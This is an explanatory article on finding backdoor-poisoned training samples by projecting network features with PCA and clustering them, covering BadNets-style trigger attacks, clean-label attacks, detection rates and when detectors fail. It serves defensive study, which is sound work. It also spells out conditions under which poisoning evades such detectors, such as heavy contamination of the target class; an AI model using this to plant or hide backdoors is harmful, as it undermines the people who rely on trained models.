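# Detecting backdoor poisoning with PCA and Gaussian mixture clustering, and when it works

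## Backdoor poisoning and the search for poisoned samples

Backdoor poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone plants altered samples in a training set, so that a model trained on it gives an output the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. In a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, this output is called the target class. The attack is hard to notice because the model works as it should without the trigger, and people check a new model by measuring its accuracy on held-out test data, which won't contain a trigger that only the attacker knows.

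One family of defences searches the training data for poisoned samples. For each training sample, it takes the network's internal representation, a long list of numbers, and looks within each class for a group of samples that sits apart from the others. These defences rely largely on two standard statistical tools. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects data onto the few directions along which they vary most, and a Gaussian mixture model (GMM) treats data as draws from several bell-shaped distributions of unknown size, centre and spread. If one of the groups is poisoned, the defender deletes it and retrains the network. This approach assumes latent separability, meaning that the poisoned samples form a group of their own.

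### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They trained a network to find road signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings, using a U.S. dataset of 8,612 images. They added pictures of stop signs with a mark about the size of a Post-it note to the training set and labeled them "speed limit". For each of the three marks they tried (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), the network classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed limits. They also stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

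A buyer of this network would have learned very little from its test scores. Average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three poisoned networks, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs was 76.3%, down from 88.3% for the clean network. The averages obscure this drop, and a buyer would not have the clean network needed to recognize it.

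### What each side controls

In that experiment, the attacker also trained the network. The victim hands over training and gets back a finished network, and the attacker may have changed the data, the learning settings or the weights. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) call this full control. Searching the training set doesn't help here, because the victim never sees the one the attacker used.

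Searching for poisoned samples makes sense under what Guo and colleagues call partial control, where the attacker can reach the data but someone else does the training. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues recreated the stop-sign attack under these conditions. Their attacker can alter some fraction of the training samples, including the labels, but cannot change the training process or the final model. This attacker could be a dishonest data curator or crowd worker, or someone who has broken into a data source. Such an attacker may still know the network's architecture and training algorithm, as Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) assume in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. But partial control makes the attack harder. On their road-sign data, Chen and colleagues could not insert the backdoor when poisoned samples made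 up 10% or less of the target class.

The defender has the entire dataset and a model trained on it, and can read the model's internal activations. But as Tamang (2026) explains in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, the defender doesn't know the trigger, the target class or the amount of poison. There may well be no poison at all. A method that always finds something to delete will damage a clean dataset, and the defender can't tell from the deletion alone that this has happened.

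Not all published methods meet these conditions. Chen and colleagues don't need a trusted set of clean samples, and they point out that earlier defences had needed 10,000 to 60,000 verified images for a task as simple as reading handwritten digits. Tran and colleagues also work without clean data, but their algorithm needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples as input. That bound is easy to supply in an experiment, but in practice the defender has to guess it.

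### Attacks that change labels and attacks that keep them

The stop-sign attack relies on mislabeled training images, such as a picture of a stop sign labeled "speed limit". Guo and colleagues call this a corrupted-label attack, and other writers call it "dirty-label". Its weakness is that a person who looks at the picture can see the mistake. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily a defender could find such images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, ran it on a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned, and ranked the images by how poorly their labels matched the classifier's predictions. The 300 worst matches included about 20 poisoned images, whereas a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. A rough filter and an hour of manual inspection therefore expose a label-changing attack, if the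 defender has a thousand trusted images.

In a clean-label attack, which Turner and colleagues call label-consistent, every poisoned sample appears correctly labelled to a human. Simply adding the trigger to correctly labelled images has little effect. When Turner and colleagues restricted the ordinary attack to such images, it exceeded 50% success on only one class, even at 25% poisoning. A model can classify these images from their content, so it learns to rely little on the trigger. Effective clean-label attacks alter the images to make their content harder for the model to use, while the label still looks correct to a person.

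Whether an attack changes labels affects both human inspection and a search in feature space. In a label-changing attack, the "speed limit" class contains stop signs, so the poisoned images differ from the rest of the class both in carrying the trigger and in what they depict. A clean-label attack removes most of the difference in what the images depict.

### Feature vectors and error rates

A neural network computes its answer in layers, and each layer turns its input into a set of numbers called activations. A sample's feature vector is the list of its *d* activations at one chosen layer. Chen and colleagues use the last hidden layer, just before the output. Tran and colleagues report results from a slightly earlier point, because their method removed the most poison there on average. In Tamang's experiments on small colour photographs, *d* is about 8,000. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives the usual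 reason for examining features, which is that training on a shared trigger tends to align the poisoned samples more with one another than with the clean samples of their class.

Two rates describe how well a detector does. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags by mistake:

TPR = TP / (TP + FN)  and  FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

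Here TP is the number of poisoned samples the detector flags, FN is the number of poisoned samples it misses, FP is the number of clean samples it flags, and TN is the number of clean samples it does not flag. Some papers, including Guo and colleagues', report the true negative rate, 1 − FPR, instead of the FPR.

The false positive rate deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the defender doesn't know the target class and has to run the detector on every class. Tran and colleagues' algorithm removes 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned samples from each class. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, an assumed maximum of 250 means removing 375 images per class, or 3,750 in total. Even if these include all the poisoned images, 3,500 of them are clean, a false positive rate of 7%. A method that deletes images only when it finds a suspicious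 group can avoid these false positives, but not reliably. On CIFAR-10 with no poisoned images, Tamang's clustering detector flagged nothing in three training runs and 1,731 and 1,499 images in two others. The runs differed only in their random seed, and Tamang has no explanation for the difference.

The attack success rate concerns the model and not the detector. It is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class, and Turner and colleagues count only inputs that don't belong to that class anyway:

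ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

where f is the model, T(x) the input with the trigger applied, y the true class and t the target class. The condition after the bar is easy to drop. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define the rate over all test inputs, and on that definition a flawless ten-class model without any backdoor would score 10%, because a tenth of the inputs are of the target class already.

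A detector doesn't need to find every poisoned sample if too few remain for the model to learn the backdoor. In one of Tran and colleagues' runs, the attack success rate was 74.2% before removal. The algorithm missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, a true positive rate of 77%, but after retraining the attack success rate was 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. The number of poisoned samples that can safely remain depends on the attack, and this backdoor was fairly weak to begin with.

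### Why the share within the class matters

Papers usually report the fraction of the whole dataset that the attacker poisoned. For a detector that examines one class at a time, the relevant number is the contamination fraction ε, the fraction of samples labelled with that class that are poisoned. The two fractions can differ by a factor of ten or more.

Suppose the dataset has N samples, and the target class holds a fraction q of them. The attacker puts pN poisoned samples under the same label. The class then has qN + pN samples, of which pN are poison. N cancels, and

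ε = p / (q + p)

In a balanced dataset with ten classes, q is 0.10. If the poison equals 1% of the dataset, ε is 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. The table gives ε for balanced datasets of different sizes.

| Poison as share of dataset (p) | ε with 2 classes | ε with 10 classes | ε with 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 9% | 33% | 83% |
| 10% | 17% | 50% | 91% |

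With a hundred classes, 1% poison already makes up half of the target class, and with any more the clean samples are the minority.

The formula needs p and q measured against the same total. If p is instead a share of the dataset after poisoning, as in Guo and colleagues' poisoning ratio, a p of 1% means ε is 9.2%, not 9.1%, and the gap widens as p grows. If the attacker alters samples that already belong to the target class, as a clean-label attacker may, the class doesn't grow and ε is p/q.

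A larger problem is that papers define "5% poisoning" differently. Tran and colleagues add 250 images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, which is 0.5% of the dataset and an ε of 4.8%. Tamang uses the same benchmark but poisons 5% of the whole dataset, which gives an ε of 33%. Comparing the two papers' "5%" results therefore means comparing contamination levels that differ sevenfold.

Tamang's results also show how the difference can affect a detector. Poisoning 10% of a chest X-ray dataset, whose target class held 25.8% of the images, gave an ε of 28%. The clustering detector caught between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each of five runs, with no false positives. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 gave an ε of 50%, and the detector flagged nothing in any run, although the attack success rate was 97.2%. The detector flags the smaller of two clusters only if it holds at most 35% of the class,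 so by definition it would miss a poisoned cluster that made up half the class. Tamang didn't check whether the clusters had separated poisoned images from clean ones, and the two datasets differ in more than ε. The experimental results also come from one preprint by one author.

A second detector, which has no such rule, failed on the same CIFAR-10 data. It ranks samples by their spectral score, the squared distance from the class mean along the direction of greatest variation. At 1% poison, a randomly chosen poisoned image outranked a randomly chosen clean one 93% of the time. At 10%, this fell to 54.5%, barely better than chance. Tamang calls the drop unexplained, but the contamination fraction ε may explain it. The feature shift Δ is the difference between the mean feature vectors of the poisoned and clean samples. The class mean lies between these two means, at a distance of ε‖Δ‖ from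 the clean mean and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one. When ε is 9%, the poisoned mean is ten times as far from the class mean as the clean mean is. When ε is 50%, the distances are equal, and a score that squares them can't distinguish the two sides, however large the shift.

### The procedure in six steps

The search for poisoned samples combines a projection with a clustering method, and either can be swapped for another. Chen and colleagues tried PCA and Gaussian mixtures but preferred a related projection, independent component analysis, with k-means, a simpler clustering method that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. Tamang combines PCA with k-means. *FL-PBM* (2026) is designed for federated learning, where many parties train a shared model on data they keep to themselves. It applies PCA and then a Gaussian mixture to each party's data before training starts. The version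 with learned features works as follows.

1. The defender trains a model on the whole dataset, including whatever poison it contains.
2. They run every training sample through the model and record its feature vector at a chosen layer.
3. They group the feature vectors by label and from here on treat each class separately.
4. They project the vectors of each class onto a few principal components, which keep the directions of greatest variation.
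5. They fit a Gaussian mixture, or another clustering method, to the projected vectors and so divide the class into groups.
6. They judge whether any of the groups is poison, remove those that are, and train a new model on the rest.

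## How a trigger shifts the features a network learns

This procedure finds poison only if training has given the poisoned samples features that set them apart from the rest of their class. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, define this assumption precisely. Let f(x) be the feature vector that the trained network computes for a sample x. For each class c, collect the feature vectors of all samples labelled c:

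H_c = { f(x_i) : y_i = c }

Latent separability holds if the set for the target class, H_t, consists of two separate clusters, one clean and one poisoned, and the set for every other class forms a single homogeneous cluster. The definition doesn't specify how far apart the two clusters must be. It applies to a network the defender has trained in the usual way, to fit the data as well as possible.

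The assumption combines four premises, and each can fail while the others hold. The network must respond strongly to the trigger. Its response must be similar across poisoned samples, or they will scatter. Clean samples of the target class must lack this response. Finally, a class without poison must form a single cluster, or the defender will find two clusters in clean data and delete one.

### Why a trigger moves the features

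A stop sign with a trigger added still looks like a stop sign, so to classify it as a speed limit sign, the network has to give the trigger enough weight to override everything else in the picture. Qi and colleagues, who take this explanation from Tran and colleagues, argue that the network therefore learns an excessively strong signal for the trigger. Only poisoned samples carry the trigger, so this signal separates them from clean samples.

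The last step of a classifier is usually linear, which makes it possible to write down how strong the signal must be. For each class c, the network computes a score w_c · f(x) + b_c from learned weights w_c and a learned offset b_c, and it picks the class with the highest score. Suppose an unmarked image x comes from class s, and its score for s exceeds its score for the target class t by a margin m(x). If the trigger changes the feature vector by δ(x), the network prefers t to s for the marked image only if

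(w_t − w_s) · δ(x) > m(x)

The more clearly the original image belongs to its own class, the larger the change has to be. All poisoned images from one source class also have to move some distance in the same direction, w_t − w_s, so there is some reason to expect them to respond similarly to the trigger.

The inequality doesn't show that marked stop signs end up apart from clean speed-limit signs, the target class. It would also hold if the trigger gave marked stop signs exactly the same features as clean speed-limit signs, and then no clustering method could tell them apart. The argument also needs a reason to expect the network to represent the trigger in features that clean speed-limit signs don't activate.

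Qi and colleagues' second explanation offers such a reason. They suggest that the network learns the backdoor as a separate rule, based on the trigger alone and largely unrelated to recognising signs, so it need not represent the two groups alike. Some evidence for a separate rule comes from a training method in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a paper by much the same group. The method trains a network on the poisoned dataset and at the same time, with greater weight, on a small set of clean images with random wrong labels. The wrong labels disrupt what the network has learned about the content of images but leave the trigger's effect intact, because none of these images carries the trigger. Flagging the samples whose given labels the network still predicted caught between 96% and 100% of the poison in each of eleven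 attacks on CIFAR-10. If the backdoor relied on the same features as the main task, the wrong labels should have disrupted it too.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) provides similar evidence from a defence that adds a side branch to the network to absorb the backdoor. Early in training, the attack success rate was much higher through the side branch than through the original one. It then fell to 0% in the original branch and stayed at 100% in the side branch. The training method is designed to produce this separation, so the result shows only that the backdoor can be separated from the main task. An ordinary network may still mix the two.

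Chen and colleagues attribute the separation to what the poisoned samples depict. After a successful backdoor attack, the network can still tell unmarked stop signs from speed limit signs, so the features of these two classes must differ. Poisoned stop signs largely resemble other stop signs, so their features should lie closer to those of stop signs than to those of the class whose label they carry. In one experiment with handwritten digits, they merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. A plot of the features showed the poisoned digits close to the genuine 4s, 5s and 6s. This explanation does not apply to clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images belong to the target class.

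### Raw inputs and learned features

All these explanations imply that the separation arises in training. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran the same clustering on activations and on raw pixels. They used MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and poisoned each class with images of another digit. They reduced the data to ten components and divided each class in two with k-means. At a 10% poisoning rate, clustering the activations separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for raw pixels.

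Clustering on raw pixels was 47% to 79% accurate, depending on the digit, which is worse than the 90% that flagging nothing would have scored. The two clusters evidently reflected some difference between the images other than poisoning, perhaps handwriting.

However, this comparison may mix different poisoning rates. For the digit 0, Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.89% on activations and an F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), of 99.83%. In a class with 10% poison, that accuracy would give an F1 score of about 99.45%. The reported score fits a class that is about one third poison. Chen and colleagues say that activations gave nearly identical results at 10%, 15% and 33% poison, so the high accuracy may well hold at all three levels. But raw pixels reached 90.8% at 33%, and if the published figures for activations come from that level, the gap at equal poisoning rates is much smaller.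 Learned features still do better, but clustering raw pixels can also reveal a trigger on simple images.

The raw signal is weaker in photographs. Tran and colleagues applied their method directly to CIFAR-10 images and could not detect the poison, even when they kept the trigger in the same place by turning off data augmentation, the random flips and shifts often applied to training images. Photographs within a class differ so much from one another that a few altered pixels make little difference. Training strengthens the signal because the trigger alone predicts the label of every image that carries it, and amplifying such a strong predictor helps the network fit the training labels.

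### How far the features move

Tran and colleagues also measured the spread of the learned features with and without poison for two attacks, one with planes labelled as birds and one with cars labelled as cats. The singular values in the table measure how much the features vary along the three directions of greatest variation.

| Class | Largest singular value | Second | Third | Shift of the class mean |
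|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, clean | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 | |
| Birds with poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 | 6.2 |
| Cats, clean | 1,017 | 892 | 878 | |
| Cats with poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 | 7.3 |

The poison raised the largest singular value by 35% for birds and 85% for cats, and the second by only 8% and 16%. Adding images raises all singular values slightly, but only by about 5% here if Tran and colleagues added 500 images to 5,000. So most of the new variation lies along one direction, as expected if the poisoned images had moved together.

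The class mean moves by only 6 or 7, compared with mean vector lengths of about 79 and 89, because poisoned images are a small share of the class. Its movement is ε‖Δ‖, where ε is that share and ‖Δ‖ is the size of the feature shift. The paper doesn't state the number of poisoned images for this table, but these two backdoors needed 500 to take hold. With 500, ε is 1/11 and ‖Δ‖ is about 68 for birds and 81 for cats. If the singular values describe the centred feature matrix, as they do according to the text, dividing them by the square root of the number of images gives the clean images' standard deviation along each direction. The caption refers to the covariance matrix instead, for which this conversion would be wrong. If the text is right, the standard deviation along the widest direction is about 17 for birds and 14 for cats, so the poisoned images moved four to six times as far.

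These two successful attacks on one kind of network show that a shift can be very large, but not how large it usually is. A detector that ranks images by their spectral score can exploit a large shift.

### How well the premises hold

The strength of the response varies a good deal. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, measured it by adding the trigger to clean images and recording how much each neuron's activation changed on average:

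TAC_k = average over x of | f_k(x) − f_k(T(x)) |

Here f_k is the activation of neuron k, T(x) is the image with the trigger, and TAC stands for trigger-activated change. The mean TAC of the two neurons that changed most had a correlation of 0.71 with the performance of several detectors, across a range of attacks on CIFAR-10 with 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the dataset poisoned. The trigger response therefore accounts for about half of the variation in detection performance.

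A higher share of poison strengthens the network's response, but it also gives the detector a larger group to find, so the correlation alone can't distinguish the two effects. *TraceGuard* (2026), a study of poisoned data for models that combine several kinds of input, avoids this problem by comparing weak, intermediate and successful backdoors built the same way with the same number of poisoned samples. Poisoned and clean samples separated more as the attack became more successful, at least in features that describe how samples relate to one another. Other features hardly separated the groups even when the backdoor worked. For example, the density of a sample's nearest neighbours identified at most 7% of the poison at a false positive rate of 5%, barely better than picking samples at random.

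This dependence partly helps the defender, because a backdoor that the network has hardly learned does less damage. But a partly learned backdoor may still work often enough for an attacker's purposes, and it can be hard to detect. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 31.8%, and even their improved detectors caught less than 60% of the poison on average.

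A network can respond similarly to poisoned samples that have little in common besides the trigger. Chen and colleagues poisoned their merged class with images of three digits, and k-means placed nearly all of them in one group rather than three, with 99.9% accuracy. The trigger itself can also vary. Zhang and colleagues computed silhouette coefficients for a fixed patch and for SSBA, an attack whose trigger differs from image to image. These coefficients compare each sample's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, and range from −1 to 1. The fixed patch scored 0.19 and SSBA scored 0.28, so the varying trigger produced slightly clearer groups. Both values are low, however, and some attackers try to scatter the network's responses to poisoned samples.

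Clean samples don't contain the trigger, but the network has to give them the same label as the poisoned samples, and it may bring the two groups' features together before the output. In *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that a backdoored network tends to map both groups to similar areas of feature space. They propose comparing gradients instead, which measure how the class score would change with each activation. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, their detector caught 97% of the poisoned samples on average, while Chen and colleagues' clustering of activations caught 7%.

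That contrast overstates the case against activations. The error rates in Yuan and colleagues' results imply that poison usually made up about 10% of the dataset, and thus about half of the target class. Looking for a small cluster fails at that proportion, as it did for Tamang. SCAn, another detector in the same comparison, also uses activations but fits two components to them. It caught at least 87% of the poison in nine of the twelve attacks, with few false positives, which would have been impossible if poisoned and clean samples had produced the same activations.

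The evidence that an unpoisoned class forms one group comes mainly from classes that researchers merged. Chen and colleagues poisoned a class of merged digits with 6s and separated the poisoned images from the clean ones with 99.93% accuracy. They made no errors on a class of warning signs, which ranged from pedestrian crossings to traffic lights and was poisoned with both stop signs and speed limit signs. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class and added poisoned cars. Their method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

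Chen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The network had one label for 7s, 8s and 9s, so it never needed to learn the differences between them, but it did need to distinguish them from 6s. These experiments show that when a class contains both clean and poisoned samples, the division between the two is stronger than the natural divisions in the class. But a class without poison has only its natural divisions, and a clustering method may still detect them. When Qi and colleagues ran activation clustering on data without poison, it flagged 3.5% of CIFAR-10 and 7.1% of GTSRB, a benchmark of German road signs.

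### The choice of layer

If the trigger has to override the content of an image, there should be a point in the network before which the content still dominates. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, looked for it by following clean and poisoned images through the layers. They ran six attacks on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with two network architectures each. At every layer l they averaged the activations of some clean images of the target class. They then measured how closely the activations a_l(x) of other images pointed in the direction of this average ā_l:

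s_l(x) = cos( a_l(x), ā_l )

The gap between the features of clean and poisoned images grew with depth and peaked somewhere in the second half of the network, where the clean images had begun to move towards the target class but the poisoned ones had not. In later layers, the trigger took effect and the poisoned images moved towards the target class too. For a patch trigger on GTSRB, the two groups looked similar by the last layer before the classification layers, which is the layer most detectors examine.

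The two explanations are compatible because they apply at different depths of the network. The features of poisoned stop signs resemble those of other stop signs through much of the network, as Chen and colleagues hold, and the trigger overrides the signs' content towards the end. Features taken too early mostly capture edges and textures, but if a defender takes them too late, the two groups may already have converged.

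To find the right layer without knowing the trigger, Jebreel and colleagues use clean images only. In the second half of the network, they look for the layer at which the average similarity of clean images to their class rises most:

l* = the l that maximises s̄_l − s̄_(l−1)

The widest gap was very likely to be at this layer or one of the two before it. Their detector sums an image's similarities across these three layers and flags the image if the total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean average. It caught 98% of poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and all of them on GTSRB, with false positive rates of 1.3% and 5.9%. Activation clustering caught 97% on CIFAR-10 but only 25% on GTSRB, and on CIFAR-10 it also flagged 32% of the clean images.

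The choice of layer probably doesn't fully explain this difference. The new detector also has a set of trusted clean images for comparison, and it screens images given to a finished model rather than cleaning a training set. The models for the two datasets also had different architectures. A later summary by Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)*, provides better evidence that the layer matters, stating that existing detectors also benefit from the same method of choosing a layer.

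Earlier results are compatible with a peak in the second half of the network. Tran and colleagues could remove the backdoor using many of the later layers. Chen and colleagues got their best results from the last hidden layer alone, but their network for digits had only four layers, so they had few to compare.

Other work casts doubt on any general rule about which layer best separates poisoned samples from clean ones. *FLARE* (2024) plots 2,000 samples at shallow, middle and deep layers. In one all-to-all attack, where the trigger shifts every class to the next one, clean and poisoned samples were clearly apart in shallow and middle layers and less so in deep ones. In such an attack, the network needs the original content as well as the trigger to arrive at the label. An all-to-all attack using WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly, left no visible separation in most layers. These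 are judgements by eye from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) instead measured the separation in each of the twelve layers of BERT, a language model, and likewise reports that the best layer depended on the attack.

### Training a network to separate the groups

The defender also decides how to train the network. Qi and colleagues point out that a network used to find poison only has to make poisoned samples stand out. It can be inaccurate, because the defender can train another one on the cleaned data. Among ordinary training choices, data augmentation widens the separation between poisoned and clean samples, and a larger network can too. Against an attack designed to suppress this separation, a network with 11.2 million parameters kept the two groups much further apart than one with 270,000.

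Zhang and colleagues changed the training algorithm itself. Ordinary training looks for weights θ with a low loss L(θ). Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change u to them:

minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ + u), for ‖u‖ ≤ ρ

With ρ set to 0.1, the neurons that responded most to the trigger responded even more, and unrelated neurons sometimes responded less. The silhouette coefficient rose from 0.19 to 0.32 for the fixed patch and from 0.28 to 0.54 for SSBA. For an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image, the new algorithm alone raised the share of poison identified by the spectral score from 33% to 91%.

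The method also spreads out the clean samples within each class. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues rescale the features using 250 trusted images per class. Activation clustering then detected 29 percentage points more poison on average over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, but it became less precise in some cases. For the fixed patch, its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 13.3%, and it detected slightly less poison than before. The gain was largest for a clean-label attack, where clustering detected none of the poison after ordinary training and all of it, without false positives, after the modified training and rescaling. The poisoned images in that attack belong to the target class, so the network must have separated them by the trigger or the other alterations to the images rather than by original class.

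Defences that suppress the backdoor during training can make detection harder, because they remove the response that clustering relies on. In the network with a side branch, for example, the original branch ended with an attack success rate of 0%, so a detector would presumably find little in its features. A defender who wants to identify the poisoned samples has to let some part of the network learn the backdoor first.

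## When principal components keep the shift

A feature vector can have hundreds or thousands of entries, and clustering works poorly on so many. PCA reduces them to a few. If the feature shift Δ lies outside the directions that PCA keeps, the poisoned and clean samples overlap after the reduction, and no clustering method can separate them. Whether PCA keeps the shift depends on how much variance the poison adds, how much the clean samples vary, and how many samples the defender has.

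### How PCA works

Take one class with n samples, each with a feature vector x_i of d entries. The defender subtracts the class mean x̄ from every vector and computes the sample covariance matrix:

S = average over i of (x_i − x̄)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ

The diagonal entries of this d × d matrix S are the variances of the individual features, and the other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. The variance along the direction of any vector u of length 1 is uᵀSu.

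The first principal component is the direction v₁ along which this variance is greatest. The second has the greatest variance among all directions at right angles to v₁, and so on, as Johnstone and Lu (2009) define them in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*. These directions are the eigenvectors of S. They satisfy S v_j = λ_j v_j, and the eigenvalue λ_j is the variance along v_j. To keep k components, the defender replaces each feature vector with k numbers:

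z_ij = v_j · (x_i − x̄), for j = 1, …, k

Software often computes the same directions from a singular value decomposition of the centred feature matrix, which has one row per sample. Dividing the square of the matrix's j-th singular value by n gives λ_j.

*FL-PBM* uses PCA partly because it does not rely on labels, which an attacker may have changed. The paper also argues that PCA makes anomalies easier to detect because it captures the dominant patterns in the data, but this is true only if the poison is one of those patterns.

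### What poison adds to the covariance

Suppose the clean samples of a class have mean μ and covariance Σ, and the poisoned samples, a fraction ε of the class, have mean μ + Δ and the same covariance. The mean of the whole class is then μ + εΔ. The clean mean lies εΔ away from it, so the clean samples have covariance Σ + ε²ΔΔᵀ when measured around the class mean. The poisoned mean lies (1 − ε)Δ away, which gives Σ + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Weighting the two by their shares of the class gives

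(1 − ε)(Σ + ε²ΔΔᵀ) + ε(Σ + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ) = Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The derivation uses only means and covariances, so the features need not be Gaussian. If the two groups have different covariances, their weighted average replaces Σ, as in the version Tran and colleagues derive.

Along a direction u, the variance of the class is uᵀΣu + ε(1 − ε)(u · Δ)². Poison adds the most variance along Δ, where the increase is ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Doubling the length of the shift quadruples this increase, while doubling the number of poisoned samples only about doubles it when ε is small.

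The singular values that Tran and colleagues measured for their two attacks can be used to check the formula. The table shows these values converted to variances, assuming 500 of the 5,500 images are poisoned. The prediction assumes that the poison adds one new direction at right angles to the old ones. It also multiplies the clean variances by 10/11, because clean images now make up only that share of the class.

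| Class | Largest variance | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, clean | 285 | 249 | 187 |
| Birds with poisoned planes, predicted | at least 384 | 259 | 226 |
| Birds with poisoned planes, measured | 473 | 265 | 232 |
| Cats, clean | 207 | 159 | 154 |
| Cats with poisoned cars, predicted | at least 539 | 188 | 145 |
| Cats with poisoned cars, measured | 645 | 193 | 152 |

The predicted and published values agree closely. In both classes, the poison direction ranks first and the natural directions move down one rank. Variation among the poisoned images, which the prediction leaves out, would explain the small excess in the second and third columns. The match also suggests that the published numbers are singular values of the feature matrix, not of the covariance matrix.

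### Variance and separation

In these two classes the shift was large enough to lead, but PCA doesn't guarantee this. How well a direction u separates the groups depends on the distance between their means relative to the spread within each group:

(u · Δ)² / uᵀΣu

PCA instead ranks each direction u by its total variance, uᵀΣu + ε(1 − ε)(u · Δ)². The first term is the spread within the groups, which raises a direction's rank even though it makes the groups harder to separate along that direction.

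PCA can discard the shift when the class varies more in another direction. Suppose the clean samples have variance σ² along Δ, the shift is 4σ long, and the poisoned fraction ε is 0.05. The poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 16σ² = 0.76σ², so the variance along Δ is 1.76σ². If the class also has a natural direction of variation at right angles to Δ, such as the difference between light and dark photographs, with variance 3σ², PCA puts that direction first, and a defender who keeps only one component loses the shift entirely.

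The lost shift would have separated most poisoned samples from clean ones. If both groups are Gaussian, a cut-off halfway between their means misclassifies only 2.3% of each. In a class of 950 clean and 50 poisoned samples, this cut-off would catch about 49 of the poisoned samples and wrongly flag about 22 clean ones.

With ε at 0.2, the poison adds 2.56σ², the total is 3.56σ², and the shift comes first. The order changes when ε(1 − ε) × 16 reaches 2, at a contamination of about 15%. In general, if Δ is at right angles to the strongest natural direction, whose variance is λ, the shift leads when

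ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > λ − σ²

Principal components with larger eigenvalues don't necessarily retain more of the distance between two groups. *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture of Two Multivariate Normal Distributions* (Chang, 1983) proved this by deriving how much of that distance any given set of components retains. Statisticians at the time ordinarily kept the components with the largest eigenvalues before clustering. In Chang's generated data, the information separating the groups lay in the components with the largest and the smallest eigenvalues.

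Scrucca (2015) reproduced that example in *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering*, with 300 points, 15 variables and a minority group of about 20%. The groups are not visible in a plot of the first two components and appear only when the last component is plotted with the first. This follows from the covariance matrix. Along one combination of the variables, the two means are about 1.3 apart and the standard deviation within each group is about 0.14, a separation of nearly ten standard deviations. But the total variance along that combination is about 0.3, while most other directions have a variance of 1 or slightly more. A defender who kept the top ten components of such data would lose most of the separation between the groups.

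Chang constructed his data to show this, but something similar happens in real measurements. *Principal component analysis based clustering for high-dimension, low-sample-size data* (2015) analyses the activity of 12,582 genes in 44 patients with one of two types of leukaemia. The sign of the second component separates the two types perfectly, while the first component doesn't. The paper also proves that, if the variance within each group along the shift is small compared with ‖Δ‖², some component has an eigenvalue close to ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² as the dimension grows, though it doesn't establish which one.

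*Integrative clustering of high-dimensional data with joint and individual clusters* (2014) cites two results that support using PCA. The first concerns k-means, which divides samples into groups so that the total squared distance within groups is as small as possible. The leading principal components solve a relaxed version of this problem, in which a sample may belong partly to each group, and one component is enough for two groups. The second result is that PCA gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the underlying factors if the noise is Gaussian and equal in all directions. When the noise is equal, Σ is σ² times the identity matrix and Δ is the leading direction for any ε, so the direction with the most variance is also the one that best separates the groups.

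The link to k-means is less reassuring when the noise is unequal, because k-means can make the same mistake. In the example with ε at 0.05, splitting the samples in half along the natural direction reduces the squared distance within groups by about 1.9σ² per sample if that direction is Gaussian, while separating the poison reduces it by 0.76σ². So k-means with two groups would divide light photographs from dark ones even without PCA.

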